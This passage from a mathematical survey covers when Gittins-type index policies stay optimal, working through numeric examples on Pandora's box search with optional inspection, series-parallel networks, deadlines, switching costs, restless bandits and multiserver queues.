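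The proof uses two independent draws of every box's prize. The searcher uses the first draws to decide which boxes to open but receives the prizes from the second draws. This costs the same as the adaptive strategy because it opens the same boxes. At each step, the strategy picks a box without knowing either of its draws, so both offer the same expected improvement over any given prize. The larger draw improves on the best prize so far by at most the sum of the two draws' separate improvements. Applying this to each box in turn shows that the second draws yield at least half as much as the first on average. The set of opened boxes is random but independent of the prizes received, so at least one fixed set does as well as the average.

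This guarantee is more useful when costs are low. If the best strategy finds 100 at a cost of 10, it earns 90, and some fixed set earns at least 50 − 10 = 40. In the earlier example of identical boxes that cost 0.95 each, the best strategy finds 100 at an average cost of 95. The guarantee is then only 50 − 95 = −45, which is less than the 0 earned by opening no boxes.

Finding a good fixed set can be hard. Boodaghians and colleagues avoid this step for trees with a limit on the number or total size of the boxes opened. They list the boxes so that each one comes directly before all its descendants, and go through the list once. At each box, the searcher opens it, skips it and its descendants, or stops. Dynamic programming finds the best choice given the best prize so far and the amount of the limit already used. This strategy is at least as good as every fixed set, so it has the same guarantee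 of half the prize.

### When one option affects all the others equally

An index policy is still optimal under some kinds of dependence, as in Nash's generalised bandit of 1980. Glazebrook (1993), in *Indices for Families of Competing Markov Decision Processes with Influence*, describes the rewards in Nash's model as multiplicatively separable. Each option has an influence factor q that depends on its state, and pulling an option earns its own reward R times the factors of all the other options.

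The swap argument shows why an index can survive. Let q₁ be option 1's factor before a pull and q₁′ its expected factor afterwards. Pulling option 1 and then option 2 earns R₁q₂ + βq₁′R₂, and the reverse order earns R₂q₁ + βq₂′R₁. If q₁ − βq₁′ and q₂ − βq₂′ are both positive, option 1 should go first when

R₁/(q₁ − βq₁′) ≥ R₂/(q₂ − βq₂′).

Each side again depends on only one option. Other options multiply both totals by the same amount, so they don't affect the comparison. If no option influences any other, every factor is 1 and both denominators are 1 − β, as in the ordinary lump-sum index. Glazebrook shows that Nash's indices can also be defined through retirement rewards or penalties.

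Suppose β = 0.9, a training course earns 2, and completing it raises the value of all later work by 10%. An ordinary job earns 3. The course has an index of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 and the job has an index of 3/0.1 = 30, so the course goes first. This order earns 2 + 0.99 × 3 = 4.97, compared with 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 for doing the job first.

If the course raised the value of other work by 20%, its denominator would be −0.08 and its index would be negative. Crosbie and Glazebrook (2000), in *Evaluating policies for generalized bandits via a notion of duality*, point out that the theory is straightforward when all indices are positive, but that this is an unnatural restriction in practice. They use the reciprocal of Nash's index to bound how much a policy loses by not being optimal. The reciprocal is easier to work with here because it passes smoothly through 0 as the course's benefit grows, whereas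 Nash's ratio rises without limit and then suddenly becomes very negative.

Nash's rule puts options with negative indices first, and the counterexample by Wu and Zhou described earlier applies in this case. Their condition on the expected discount rules the case out by keeping every denominator positive.

Crosbie and Glazebrook's *Index Policies and a Novel Performance Space Structure* (2000) extends the model to options with children. These generalised branching bandits include both Nash's problem and the discounted branching bandit as special cases. The swap works as before if q′ is the expected product of the children's factors. To prove optimality in general, the paper splits the system into two subsystems. Each subsystem satisfies its own conservation laws, like those behind the adaptive greedy algorithm, and provides one of the two sets of indices that make up the optimal policy.

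In Nash's model, an option must affect all the others in the same proportion. If the course improved only one of two waiting jobs, its value would depend on whether that job was still waiting, so no number calculated from the course alone could rank it correctly.

### Routes that split and rejoin

An index policy can also remain optimal when an option has several parents, if the decision maker is pursuing a single goal. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, prove this for series-parallel networks, which are built by combining single steps in series or in parallel. In a series combination, one part must be complete before the next can begin, while in a parallel combination, completing any one part is enough. The parts can themselves be combinations, so routes can split and rejoin many times.

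The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Steps succeed or fail independently, and a step doesn't change while it waits.
- A step's chance of success never rises after a failure, and a fixed number of failures closes it for good.
- Discounting is exponential.
- The only reward comes on reaching the goal, and steps cost nothing but time.

Suppose a firm earns 100 when it launches a product, with β = 0.9 per step and one attempt at each step. It can try to buy a licence, which would let it launch at once. Or it can make the product itself, which requires a component from either of two suppliers and then a safety certificate. The certificate has two possible parents, since either supplier's component makes it available.

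| Step | Chance of success | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0.8 | 87.8 |
| Licence | 0.3 | 73.0 |
| First supplier | 0.5 | 69.1 |
| Second supplier | 0.4 | 65.6 |

Tan and colleagues define the index of a step as the smallest solution of

α = c · R(α), where c = βp/(1 − β(1 − p)).

Here p is the step's chance of success, and R(α) is the value of what remains after it succeeds, when a retirement reward of α is available. For the first supplier, c = 0.45/0.55 = 0.818. Once the component arrives, applying for the certificate is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2α) = 72 + 0.18α. Solving α = 0.818 × (72 + 0.18α) gives α = 69.1.

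The firm should therefore try the licence first because it leads straight to the launch, even though it is the least likely step to succeed. The firm earns 54.8 with this order, compared with 54.1 if it starts with the first supplier.

The index works because the firm no longer needs the second supplier once the first has delivered. The value of trying a supplier depends only on that step and what comes after it, not on the state of the alternatives. Tan and colleagues prove, by induction on the parts of the network, that every part satisfies the Whittle condition.

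The single reward is essential. The four-box example, where either B or C leads to D, has the same shape as two suppliers followed by a certificate. The index failed there because B held a prize of its own, whose usefulness depended on what the searcher had already found. The theorem also requires a series-parallel network, and adding a link from the middle of one route to the middle of another generally produces a network that isn't. The assumption that success never becomes likelier after a failure seems less important. It gives the simple formula for c, but a single step would have an index without it, because a single step involves no choice of what to work on.

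The time to compute all the indices grows at most in proportion to the total number of allowed attempts times the depth of nesting. On test networks with up to 600 steps and 20,000 allowed attempts, the computation took less than 15 seconds, while a standard dynamic programming solver did not finish any of these networks in 15 minutes.

Giving every route its own copy of a step it shares with others can change the answer. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a reward received after time T is worth e^(−T). A reliable method takes 2.5 units of time, so it is worth 0.082. The alternative is a preparatory step that takes 1 unit and always succeeds. It opens 20 quick steps, each taking 0.1 units and reaching the goal with probability 0.1. Starting with the preparatory step is worth 0.177. If each quick step has its own copy of the preparation, each 10% chance appears to need a separate unit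 of preparation time, and the reliable method looks better.

### When every part is needed

The theorem doesn't extend to parts that must all be completed but can be done in any order. Suppose β = 0.9 and a product will pay 30 once a firm has both a permit and a working prototype. Applying for the permit costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.9. Building the prototype costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.5. The firm can try each only once, and collecting the 30 takes one further step.

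| Income available from other work | Permit first | Prototype first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per step | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 2 per step | 21.5 | 21.9 |

If the firm has no other work, it should apply for the permit first, because a refusal saves it the cost of the prototype. If it could earn 2 per step elsewhere, it should build the prototype first, because time is more valuable and the prototype is more likely to fail, so the firm can abandon a doomed project sooner. The best order changes when income from other work is about 1.1 per step, although the project is worth starting at any such income up to 3.0. The permit and the prototype therefore can't each have an index that is right regardless of what other work is available.

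Tan and colleagues show that this difficulty remains even if steps use up only time. If a network can contain both parts where any one option is enough and parts where all are necessary, computing the value of the best policy is weakly NP-hard. "Weakly" means the proof relies on probabilities written with many digits, so a fast method might still exist for probabilities with fewer digits. The result holds even when the "all necessary" parts are pairs of steps with at most two attempts each.

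The proof encodes the problem of dividing an even number of integers into two groups with the same number of integers and the same sum. Each integer becomes a pair of steps, and the decision maker can start with either one. Both ways of starting have the same index, but they preserve different amounts of the value of later work. Choosing the first step in each pair then amounts to assigning each integer to a group.

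If the permit had to come before the prototype, the two steps would form a chain and the ordinary theorem would apply. When the firm can choose the order, we can still treat the whole project as one option, but that option contains that choice.

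## When there is a choice inside an option

A closed box that the searcher may take without opening is a simpler superprocess than the firm's project. For example, a student who is sure enough about one school may accept a place there without paying for a visit, as Fu, Li and Liu note in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022). This freedom cannot hurt the searcher, but it makes the best policy much harder to find.

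### Taking a box unopened

As in Weitzman's problem, only the best find counts and there is no discounting. Box A costs 1 to open, holds 14 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. The searcher may also take it unopened, which is worth 7 on average and ends the search. Suppose the alternative is a sure prize of a:

| Action | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Take A unopened | 7 | a is below 2 |
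| Open A and keep the better prize | 6 + a/2 | a is between 2 and 12 |
| Leave A | a | a is above 12 |

If a is close to 0, opening the box wastes money, because the alternative is hardly better than an empty box. If a is 8, opening is worth 10, because the searcher has a good prize to fall back on.

The upper threshold of 12 is A's reservation value. The lower threshold is its backup value h, which solves

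E[max(h − X, 0)] = c,

where X is the prize and c the cost of opening. At h, the chance to fall back on the alternative is worth exactly what it costs to look. Scully and Doval (2024), in *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, credit this analysis to Doval's *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (2018).

A still has a Gittins index of 12, and opening the box is the best action at that point. But if A is the only option, a policy that always opens it earns 6 instead of 7. The loss can be much larger. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (Chawla, Christou and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of boxes, one of which costs 19 to open and holds 8,000 with probability 1/400 and otherwise 1. Taking this box unopened earns 21 on average, while opening it earns 2. Its index is 400, so the index policy opens it.

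The Whittle condition fails for A because the best action changes with a. Scully and Terenin point out that a box with optional inspection satisfies the condition only if opening it is never worthwhile. For A, the cost of opening would have to be at least 3.5.

### An order that depends on what turns up

Box B costs 0.6 to open and holds 13 with probability 0.4, so its mean is 5.2 and its reservation value is 11.5. If the searcher has to open a box before taking it, starting with A is better, since it earns 8.3 and starting with B earns 8.2.

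Now suppose the searcher may take a box unopened. If the first box is empty, they should take the other without looking. Starting with A then earns 8.6 and starting with B earns 8.8, so the best order reverses. Leaving A until last is better because the searcher then skips the more expensive inspection.

A third box, C, is free to open and holds either 5 or nothing. The searcher should clearly open it first, and the result determines what to do next:

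| C holds | Expected value if A is next | Expected value if B is next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

With 5 in hand, the searcher no longer wants to take either box unopened, so Weitzman's order is right again. No fixed ranking of A and B works in both cases. Fu and colleagues credit Doval with discovering that the best order of two boxes can depend on the contents of a third.

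Doval also found a sufficient condition for the index policy to remain optimal. One safe case that is easy to check is when the prize in hand is at least as large as the backup value of every closed box. Opening any box and keeping the better prize is then at least as good as taking the box unopened, so the searcher loses nothing by following Weitzman's rule. Here the prize of 5 exceeds the backup values of both A (2) and B (1).

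### Two phases, and why the first is hard

Fu and colleagues strengthen an earlier result of Guha, Munagala and Sarkar to show that some optimal policy always has a simple form. The searcher goes through a chosen set of boxes in a fixed order, opening each one except the last and comparing its prize with a threshold set for that box. As soon as a prize meets its threshold, the searcher switches for good to Weitzman's rule on all the remaining boxes. If no prize does, they take the last box in the set unopened.

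In the example, the first phase consists of C, then B, then A. If C and B are both empty, the searcher takes A. If C holds 5, they switch to Weitzman's rule and open A. If C could hold other amounts, they should switch for any prize above 1.67.

Choosing the order for the first phase is NP-hard. In the proof by Fu and colleagues, every box holds 0, 1/2 or 1, with a mean below 1/2 and a reservation value of at least 1/2. The order is the only choice left, because the searcher stops after finding a 1, switches to Weitzman's rule after finding a 1/2, and takes the last box without opening it if all the others hold 0.

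The proof then encodes the problem of dividing a set of integers into two groups with equal sums. Each integer becomes a box, and there are two extra boxes. One has a high reservation value but costs a lot to open, so, like A, it should come last unless an opened box contains 1/2. The other is a divider, and the best order places the integer boxes before and after it so that the sums of the two groups are as close as possible. The middle prize is essential because an efficient method exists when every box holds either 0 or 1.

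Beyhaghi and Cai's *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) uses the two-phase form to show that the problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete. Given an order, one can compute the thresholds and check the policy's payoff in polynomial time.

Near-optimal policies are easier to find. The better of two simple policies, Weitzman's rule and taking the box with the highest mean, guarantees at least half of the best possible earnings. Guha and colleagues raised this to 80% in 2008, in a paper about choosing wireless channels. For any fixed percentage, both 2022 papers give methods that come within that percentage of the optimum in time polynomial in the number of boxes. Fu and colleagues round the prizes so that the best prize so far can take only a few values. A policy then splits into a few blocks within which the order hardly matters, and dynamic programming can search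 over the blocks.

### Fixing the inner choice in advance

These methods apply only to boxes with two actions. A more general approach is to decide beforehand how to work on each option. This turns every superprocess into an ordinary option, and the searcher can then follow the indices. Chawla and colleagues call this a committing policy. The searcher can still use what they find to choose which option to work on, but can't change how they work on it.

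If C is equally likely to hold 5 or nothing, the optimal policy earns 9.3 on average. The best committing policy opens A and B whenever it reaches them, and earns 9.05. With n boxes and one prize to keep, it never helps to mark more than one box as "take unopened", which leaves only n + 1 committing policies to compare. Scully and Doval cite a proof by Beyhaghi and Kleinberg that the best of these earns at least 63% of the optimum.

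With more complicated options, comparing all the combinations becomes impossible, so we need a way to choose for each option separately. Scully and Doval do this with local approximation, which compares a fixed way of working on an option with a smaller copy of that option. In the copy, every prize and cost is multiplied by α, but the searcher is still free to make the inner choice. The fixed way keeps a share α if the searcher would be at least as well off with it as with the copy, whatever the value of the sure alternative. That value is not multiplied by α.

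Always opening A earns at least 6/7, or 86%, of the best achievable value. The worst case is an alternative worth 0, where opening earns 6 instead of 7. Always taking A guarantees only 58%, because it gives up the chance of beating a good alternative. Choosing at random in advance, with probability 0.745 of opening A and otherwise taking it, guarantees 89%. Scully and Doval call this local hedging.

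If every option keeps a share of at least α, the index policy for the fixed options earns at least α times the optimum, however many options there are. The proof uses capped values, like the proof for Weitzman's rule. It assigns each option a random value W. The probability that W is at most a equals the slope, at a, of the option's value as a function of the alternative's value. For A, the slope is 0 below 2, 1/2 between 2 and 12, and 1 above 12, so W is 2 or 12 with equal probability.

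The expected value of the largest W is Brown and Smith's upper bound, which is exact when no option contains a choice. For A, B and C it is 9.35, slightly above the 9.3 that the searcher can earn. The bound is too high because it counts A as worth at least 2 even when A is empty, as if the searcher could look inside and still take A as an unopened box.

We now replace the fixed options, one at a time, with their smaller copies. At each step the other options act as the alternative, so by the definition of α the expected largest value can't rise. After the last replacement, every option is α times its original size, so the expected largest value is α times the upper bound. The fixed options therefore earn at least that much.

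The fixed way can come within some factor of the best plan against each sure alternative and still do much worse when there are many options. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, a buyer needs one item, and each of n sellers offers a choice between a price of 1 and a free draw that sets the price at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Against any single sure alternative, accepting the price of 1 costs at most twice as much as the best plan. But with n sellers, a buyer who always accepts the sure price pays 1, while one who always chooses the draw pays 1/2ⁿ on average. The sure price fails the test for local approximation because the test leaves the alternative at its original size.

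### The guarantees

Most of the known ratios are for keeping costs low, where the fixed way may cost at most some multiple of the optimum:

| Choice inside the option | Cost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|
| Buy an item with or without checking its price | at most 4/3 |
| Peek cheaply before paying to open, or open at once | at most √2, about 1.41 |
| Inspect several necessary parts in any order | at most 2 |

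Scully and Doval proved the first, and Chawla and colleagues proved the other two. If a problem mixes these options, the largest of their ratios applies. The ratios also hold when the buyer needs several items, subject to a matroid constraint.

The case in the last row resembles the permit and the prototype, since every part is necessary and the parts can be done in any order. The proof of the factor of 2 shows that a plan achieving it exists, but not how to find one efficiently. With two parts, a fixed order that ignores what the first part reveals can achieve a factor of 1.62. With more parts, the guarantee for fixed orders gets worse, and finding the right order means comparing all of them.

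Chawla and colleagues have no constant bound for some inner choices. In one of their problems, the only way to learn about an item's price is to pay to find out whether it is above or below a chosen figure. Their guarantee for this problem weakens as the mean price grows relative to the median or to the item's index.

Maximising prizes is harder than minimising costs. When maximising, local hedging may keep only half of an option's value. The box that might hold 8,000 is close to this case, since always taking it keeps 5%, always opening it keeps 10%, and the best random mix of the two keeps 54%. Yet taking the box is never a serious mistake, because opening it gains at most 0.95 over the better of taking it and leaving it, which is small next to a mean of 21. Taking it scores badly only because the test allows proportional losses but not small absolute ones.

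Chawla and colleagues therefore add a bonus of 10% of the box's mean to the "take" action. With this bonus, every box keeps at least 68.2%, and subtracting the 10% leaves an overall guarantee of 58.2%. Earlier methods do better for a single prize, but the new result is useful when the searcher may keep several prizes, such as one from each group. The best efficient method for that case had guaranteed only half.

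Scully and Terenin describe a different approach by Bowers, Lindgren and Waggoner, which guarantees half of the optimum. It can be seen as a first step towards estimating the most relevant alternative to each option, given everything else available, and then working on the option in the way that is best against that alternative.

### When unlocked options contain choices

Suppose a laboratory can follow up a lead with either a quick study or a thorough one, but not both. The quick study costs 1 and finds a prize of 10 with probability 0.4. The thorough study costs 3 and finds it with probability 0.7. The thorough study is best if the alternative is worth less than 3.33, the quick one is best between 3.33 and 7.5, and dropping the lead is best above 7.5.

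If a preliminary step unlocks only the lead, the step's cost determines whether the choice of study still matters. At a cost of 1, the step has an index of 5. The laboratory should plan on the quick study if the alternative is worth between 3.33 and 5, and on the thorough one if it is worth less, so the conflict remains. At a cost of 2, the index is 2.86. The laboratory then takes the step only when everything else is worth less than 2.86, where the thorough study is always best. It can fix that choice in advance without loss, and the index policy remains optimal. A choice further down the tree can therefore make the index policy suboptimal only if the best option changes within the range of alternative values for which the parent is worth starting. This shortcut no longer works if the step also unlocks other leads, because their results might raise the value of the alternative above 3.33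 before the laboratory chooses a study.

Where the conflict remains, the laboratory can commit to one kind of study for each lead. This leaves an ordinary branching problem, whose indices come from the usual recursion. For the lead on its own, the thorough study keeps 76% of the value and the quick one 75%. But these shares may not hold once the cost of earlier steps is included. If the preliminary step costs 3 and there is no alternative, the project earns 1 with the thorough study and nothing with the quick one. The laboratory should therefore choose the commitment for the whole project, including the cost of reaching the lead. The theorem of Chawla and colleagues allows this because it covers any option with a limited number of steps and no loops, including a parent together with everything it unlocks. When all the amounts are costs to be minimized, this problem doesn't arise, because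 a ratio proved for the child also holds for the parent.

Some loss from committing is unavoidable even in very small problems. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, a buyer can open a box for 1, or first peek for 0.25 and then decide whether to pay 1 to open it. The price inside is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A second item is free to inspect and is available half the time, at a price of 2. If it is available, the buyer should peek. If not, they should open the box at once, since they will have to open it anyway. This policy costs 1.875 on average, while committing in advance to either peeking or opening costs 2 on average.

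It is also unsafe to rule out a way of working because it is never the best against a sure alternative. Chawla and colleagues give a case with two sellers:

- The first charges 3 for a quote, which is 0 or 50 with equal probability.
- The second offers a fixed price of 5 or a free draw. Half the time, the draw gives the item away. Otherwise, the buyer chooses between paying 12 and a second draw for a price of 0 or 50.

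Against any sure alternative, entering the draw with the 12 as the fallback is never best. If the alternative costs less than 20, planning on the second draw is better, and if it costs more, the fixed price of 5 is better. But when both sellers are available, the buyer should enter the draw and, if it fails, pay for the first seller's quote with the 12 in reserve. This plan costs 4.5 on average, less than the fixed price.

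Committing loses nothing when the Whittle condition holds, but few kinds of superprocess are known to satisfy it. Ordinary branching bandits and the single-goal series-parallel networks that Tan and colleagues study both do. Scully and Terenin also point to Glazebrook's work from 1979, on options that the decision maker can stop, and from 1982, on sufficient conditions for superprocesses in general. Fershtman and Pavan's condition for irrevocable choices, given earlier, plays a similar role.

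## When time works differently: deadlines, switching costs and parallel work

Even when options are independent and contain no inner choice, the index policy can fail because of how time passes. The swap argument relies on the assumption that exchanging two neighbouring pulls changes nothing else. A deadline, a switching cost or a second worker can each make that assumption false.

### Deadlines

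Suppose β = 0.9 and a prospector has two pulls left, with one P and two S's available. As before, P costs 1 and has an even chance of unlocking two G's that pay 10 each, while S pays 3. P has the higher index, 4.07 against 3. But after P there is time for only one more pull, so starting with P earns −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 3) = 4.85 on average. Pulling S twice earns more, 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. With three pulls left, starting with P is better again, earning an average of 10.1 against 7.4 for starting with S.

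Swapping the order of two pulls leaves the same future only if everything they unlock still fits before the deadline. Options that unlock others therefore lose the most value under a deadline. P, for example, has a negative reward of its own, so all its value comes from later pulls. If every option takes one step and unlocks nothing, pulling the option with the highest index first is optimal for any deadline.

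A deadline also lowers the value of trying an option to learn about it. In the earlier drug example, the less tested drug was narrowly ahead. With only two patients left to treat, its value is 0.43, against 0.47 for the better-tested drug, so the better-tested drug goes first.

The obvious fix is to count only the rewards that fit into the time left. P's index is then −1 with one pull left, 2.41 with two, and 4.07 with three or more, which gives the right choice in both cases above. *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Niño-Mora, 2005) develops such an index for ordinary bandits. The time left becomes part of each option's state, so options change even when nobody works on them. Each option still has a well-defined index, which is the wage per pull at which working and resting are equally good with that much time left. The algorithm starts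 from the last period, where the index is the immediate reward, and uses each result to compute the next. In Niño-Mora's experiments, the index came close to the Gittins index after a few periods.

This rule isn't optimal either. Suppose three pulls are left. One option pays 4 once, and another pays nothing on its first two pulls and 10 on the third. Their indices are 4 and 2.99, so the rule picks the first option. That leaves too few pulls to reach the 10, which is worth 8.1 after discounting. Fitting blocks of work into a fixed time is a packing problem, and the best choice depends on which blocks fit together.

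A distant deadline hardly matters. If every pull lasts one step, rewards lie between 0 and R, and T steps remain, the ordinary Gittins policy loses at most β^T · R/(1−β). With β = 0.9 and 50 steps left, the loss is at most about 5% of R. A constant chance that the work ends after each step causes no loss, because it is equivalent to ordinary discounting.

### Discounting that isn't exponential

Suppose that a reward t days away is worth 1/(1+t) of its face value. One job takes a day and pays 10 on completion, and another takes three days and pays 40. The better order depends on when the work begins:

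| Work begins | Short job first | Long job first |
|---|---|---|
| today | 13.00 | 12.00 |
| in 4 days | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| in 10 days | 3.50 | 3.52 |

Exponential discounting is the only kind in which a delay always multiplies both totals by the same factor and so never changes their ranking.

Someone who always measures delays from the present will plan to do the long job first, then change their mind as the date approaches. Measuring delays from a fixed starting date lets them keep to one plan, but the ranking then depends on the current date, which an option's type can't include.

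The second case can arise from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a firm's market may collapse at any time, at a constant rate that the firm doesn't know. If the firm's beliefs about the daily rate follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that the market survives t days is 1/(1+t). Each day the market survives, the firm lowers its estimate of the rate and becomes more patient, so it is more willing to start with the long job.

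*Pandora's Box Problem Over Time* (Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) studies searches where only the best find counts. Costs and prizes can depend on the date in any way, so the model also covers deadlines. Opening a box may take time, and a prize may lose value after the searcher finds it. A box then has no single reservation value. The paper replaces each box with one copy per date and requires the searcher to open at most one copy of each box, on that copy's date.

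Finding the best strategy is NP-hard, and the guarantee in the general case is just under 5% of the optimum. It rises to about 12% if opening a box takes no time, and to 73% if time matters only because found prizes lose value. All of these results are for boxes that don't have to be unlocked first.

### Switching costs

If switching between options costs money, the cost of a pull depends on the pull before it, so exchanging two pulls also changes the switches on either side of them. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that no index policy is optimal in general. *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (2021) extends the result to the problem of bringing one option to its target at the lowest cost. No index is optimal for that problem, even if every switch costs the same and the index is allowed to depend on whether an option is already under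 way.

A small example shows why. Let β = 0.9, and suppose that it costs 2 to start or return to any option that isn't under way. There are three options:

- a steady job that pays 4.5 per step and is under way
- a steady job that pays 5 per step and isn't under way
- a single task that pays 8 and isn't under way

Staying with the first job earns 45. Switching to the second job earns 50 − 2 = 48, while doing the task and then returning to the first job earns −2 + 8 + 0.9 × (45 − 2) = 44.7. Any optimal index must therefore rank the second job above the first, and the first above the task. But if only the second job and the task are available, starting with the task earns −2 + 8 + 0.9 × 48 = 49.2, while starting with the job earns 48. The task is less attractive when it interrupts the first job because returning to that job incurs another switching cost. Starting the second job incurs a switching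 cost whether or not the task comes first.

Part of the index rule still holds in ordinary bandits where every switch costs the same. If the current option has the highest Gittins index, calculated without switching costs, it is best to continue with it. By the usual argument, moving its pulls earlier loses no reward, and doing so can only postpone or remove switches.

Choosing where to switch is harder. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* builds on a proposal by Asawa and Teneketzis to give each state two indices: the ordinary Gittins index for continuing, and a switching index that includes the cost of starting. In the example, the switching index is 6 for the task and 4.8 for the second job, which gives the right order when neither is under way. But 6 is also higher than the first job's index of 4.5, so the rule would wrongly interrupt that job for the task.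 The two indices therefore only partially describe optimal policies.

Some special cases have better results. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) guarantees half of the best average reward for a class of problems in which an option's state is more likely to have changed the longer nobody has worked on it. The guarantee still holds when each option has one cost for leaving it and another for entering it. *Gittins index for simple family of Markov bandit processes with switching cost* (2019) proves that a Gittins index policy remains optimal despite switching costs in an ordinary bandit with finitely many states, if the aim is the highest long-run average reward. The costs of a limited number of switches make no difference to an average over infinite time.

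In a queue, however, jobs keep arriving and the number of switches has no limit. *Queuing for Inference* (2026) studies a queue in which interrupting a job loses work. Suppose the longer a job has run, the less likely it is to finish soon. Its index then falls as the server works on it, so two jobs that have had equal service keep overtaking each other. The server would split its time between them if interruptions lost no work, but when they do, the Gittins policy interrupts jobs infinitely often and the queue becomes unstable. Treating a longer stretch of work as one uninterruptible pull would limit the number of switches.

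### Options that change while unattended

Deadlines and switching costs are both cases of the more general restless bandit problem, in which options can change while nobody works on them. *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems* models switching costs this way, since an option stops being under way when the decision maker leaves it. In Whittle's version, the decision maker works on M of N options at each step. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even when nothing is random. PSPACE-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

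Whittle proposed relaxing the limit so that it holds only on average. This gives an upper bound on what any policy can earn, and it lets us consider each option separately, with a subsidy for every step that the option rests. An option's Whittle index is the subsidy at which working and resting are equally good, and Whittle's policy works on the M options with the highest indices. For options that do not change while resting, this index is the Gittins index. The Whittle index exists only if raising the subsidy never makes working best in a state where resting was best, and we have to check this for each kind of option.

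Suppose β = 0.9 and there are two offers. One pays 10 and stays open. The other pays 9, but disappears with probability 1/2 after each step in which it is not taken. Taking the 9 first earns 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, while taking the 10 first earns only 10 + 0.9 × ½ × 9 = 14.05 on average. Yet the Whittle indices are 10 and 9, so the index policy takes the 10 first. Taking the 9 gives up one step's subsidy, whether now or later, so it is best to take it at once if the subsidy is below 9 and never if it is above. The index is therefore 9 regardless of how likely the offer is to disappear.

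The index gives the right order when there are always far more offers than people to take them. Losing a 9 then does no harm, because another offer is waiting and time is the scarce resource. This is why the main guarantees concern large populations. Whittle conjectured that the policy's average reward per option approaches the optimum as M and N grow in a fixed ratio. According to Niño-Mora's review, Weber and Weiss showed that this is not always true. It is true if, in a population so large that chance averages out, the proportions of options in each state would settle at the same values under the policy from any starting point. That condition is usually hard to check, but it holds for options with three states.

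Verloop's *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016) gives similar results for options that come and go, including some without a Whittle index. In its main example, customers may leave a queue unserved. The proposed ranking of customers doesn't depend on the arrival rate or the number of servers, and the policy never serves a class with a negative index.

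Large populations also help with deadlines. Niño-Mora's review describes policies by Zhang and Frazier for restless bandits with a fixed end date. Under a technical condition, the total loss stays below a constant however large the number of options, N, becomes. Otherwise it grows at most in proportion to √N, so the loss per option still shrinks as N grows.

### Several workers and irregular arrivals

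With two workers, a good order also has to keep both of them busy. Let β = 0.9, and suppose there are two single tasks that pay 3 each and a parent that pays 2 and unlocks a child that pays 2. The indices are 3, 3 and 2, so the workers do both single tasks first. One worker then does the parent and the child while the other is idle, and the total is 6 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 9.42. If one worker starts with the parent instead, both are busy for two steps and they earn 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Following the indices is still optimal for a single worker.

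This loss becomes small relative to the total waiting cost in a busy queue, where every server nearly always has work. *Parallel scheduling of multiclass M/M/m queues* (Glazebrook and Niño-Mora, 1997) studies customers who may return as another type after service. The extra waiting cost under Klimov's rule stays below a fixed limit for any arrival rates and number of servers, if the servers can keep up. The optimal cost grows without limit as the load approaches capacity, so the relative loss approaches zero.

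Hong and Scully (2023), in *Performance of the Gittins Policy in the G/G/1 and G/G/k*, consider jobs of almost any length distribution that the servers can interrupt without loss. With k servers and Poisson arrivals, the Gittins policy leaves at most

3.775 · (k − 1) · ln(1/(1 − ρ))

more jobs in the system on average than the best policy, where ρ is the average fraction of servers that are busy. For two servers, the limit is 8.7 jobs at a load of 90%, 17.4 at 99% and 26.1 at 99.9%. For comparison, a single-server queue with exponentially distributed job lengths, unknown in advance, holds 9, 99 and 999 jobs on average at these loads. The guarantee therefore says little at 90% but a lot at 99.9%.

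The proof reuses the integral over W(r) from the earlier single-server proof, and that formula holds in any such queue. Whenever at least k jobs are present, all the servers are busy, so the system never falls far behind a single server with the same total speed.

Non-Poisson arrivals add a separate term to the bound, λ(A_max − A_min), where λ is the arrival rate and A_max and A_min are the longest and shortest expected waits for the next arrival, given the time since the last one. With Poisson arrivals, the expected wait never changes, so the term is 0. If a job arrives every hour on the hour, the expected wait ranges from one hour to zero, so the term is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 job. The bound fails if the expected wait can grow without limit, as it does when the gaps between arrivals follow a power law.

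Hong and Scully also allow servers that need time to start up after being idle. With one server and Poisson arrivals, the Gittins policy is still optimal among policies that never leave the server idle when there is work. This delay is easier to handle than a switching cost because it doesn't arise when the server moves from one job to another.

*Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) presents a policy for known job lengths that does better than the index rule with several servers, even though the index rule is near-optimal at high load.

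Few of these guarantees allow one job to unlock several others. The main exception is Glazebrook's 2003 analysis of Klimov's rule, which covers undiscounted branching bandits with parallel servers, although its heavy-traffic result needs additional conditions. *On Resolving Non-Preemptivity in Multitask Scheduling* (2024) allows a job to consist of tasks with prerequisites, but only one task from each job can run at a time. It describes the best way to run tasks from the same job in parallel as an open problem.

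| Result | Guarantee with several servers | Can a job unlock others? |
|---|---|---|
| Glazebrook and Niño-Mora | loss bounded at every load | at most one, when a customer returns |
| Glazebrook | near-optimal at high load, under extra conditions | yes, any number |
| Hong and Scully | explicit bound, near-optimal at high load | no |
| *On Resolving Non-Preemptivity in Multitask Scheduling* | near-optimal at high load | only the next task of the same job |

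According to Scully and Terenin, a variant of the Gittins policy keeps the average completion time within twice the optimum when an adversary chooses when jobs arrive and what kind they are. Completion time here is measured from the start of the whole process. They know of no similar guarantee for time measured from each job's own arrival.

### Without discounting

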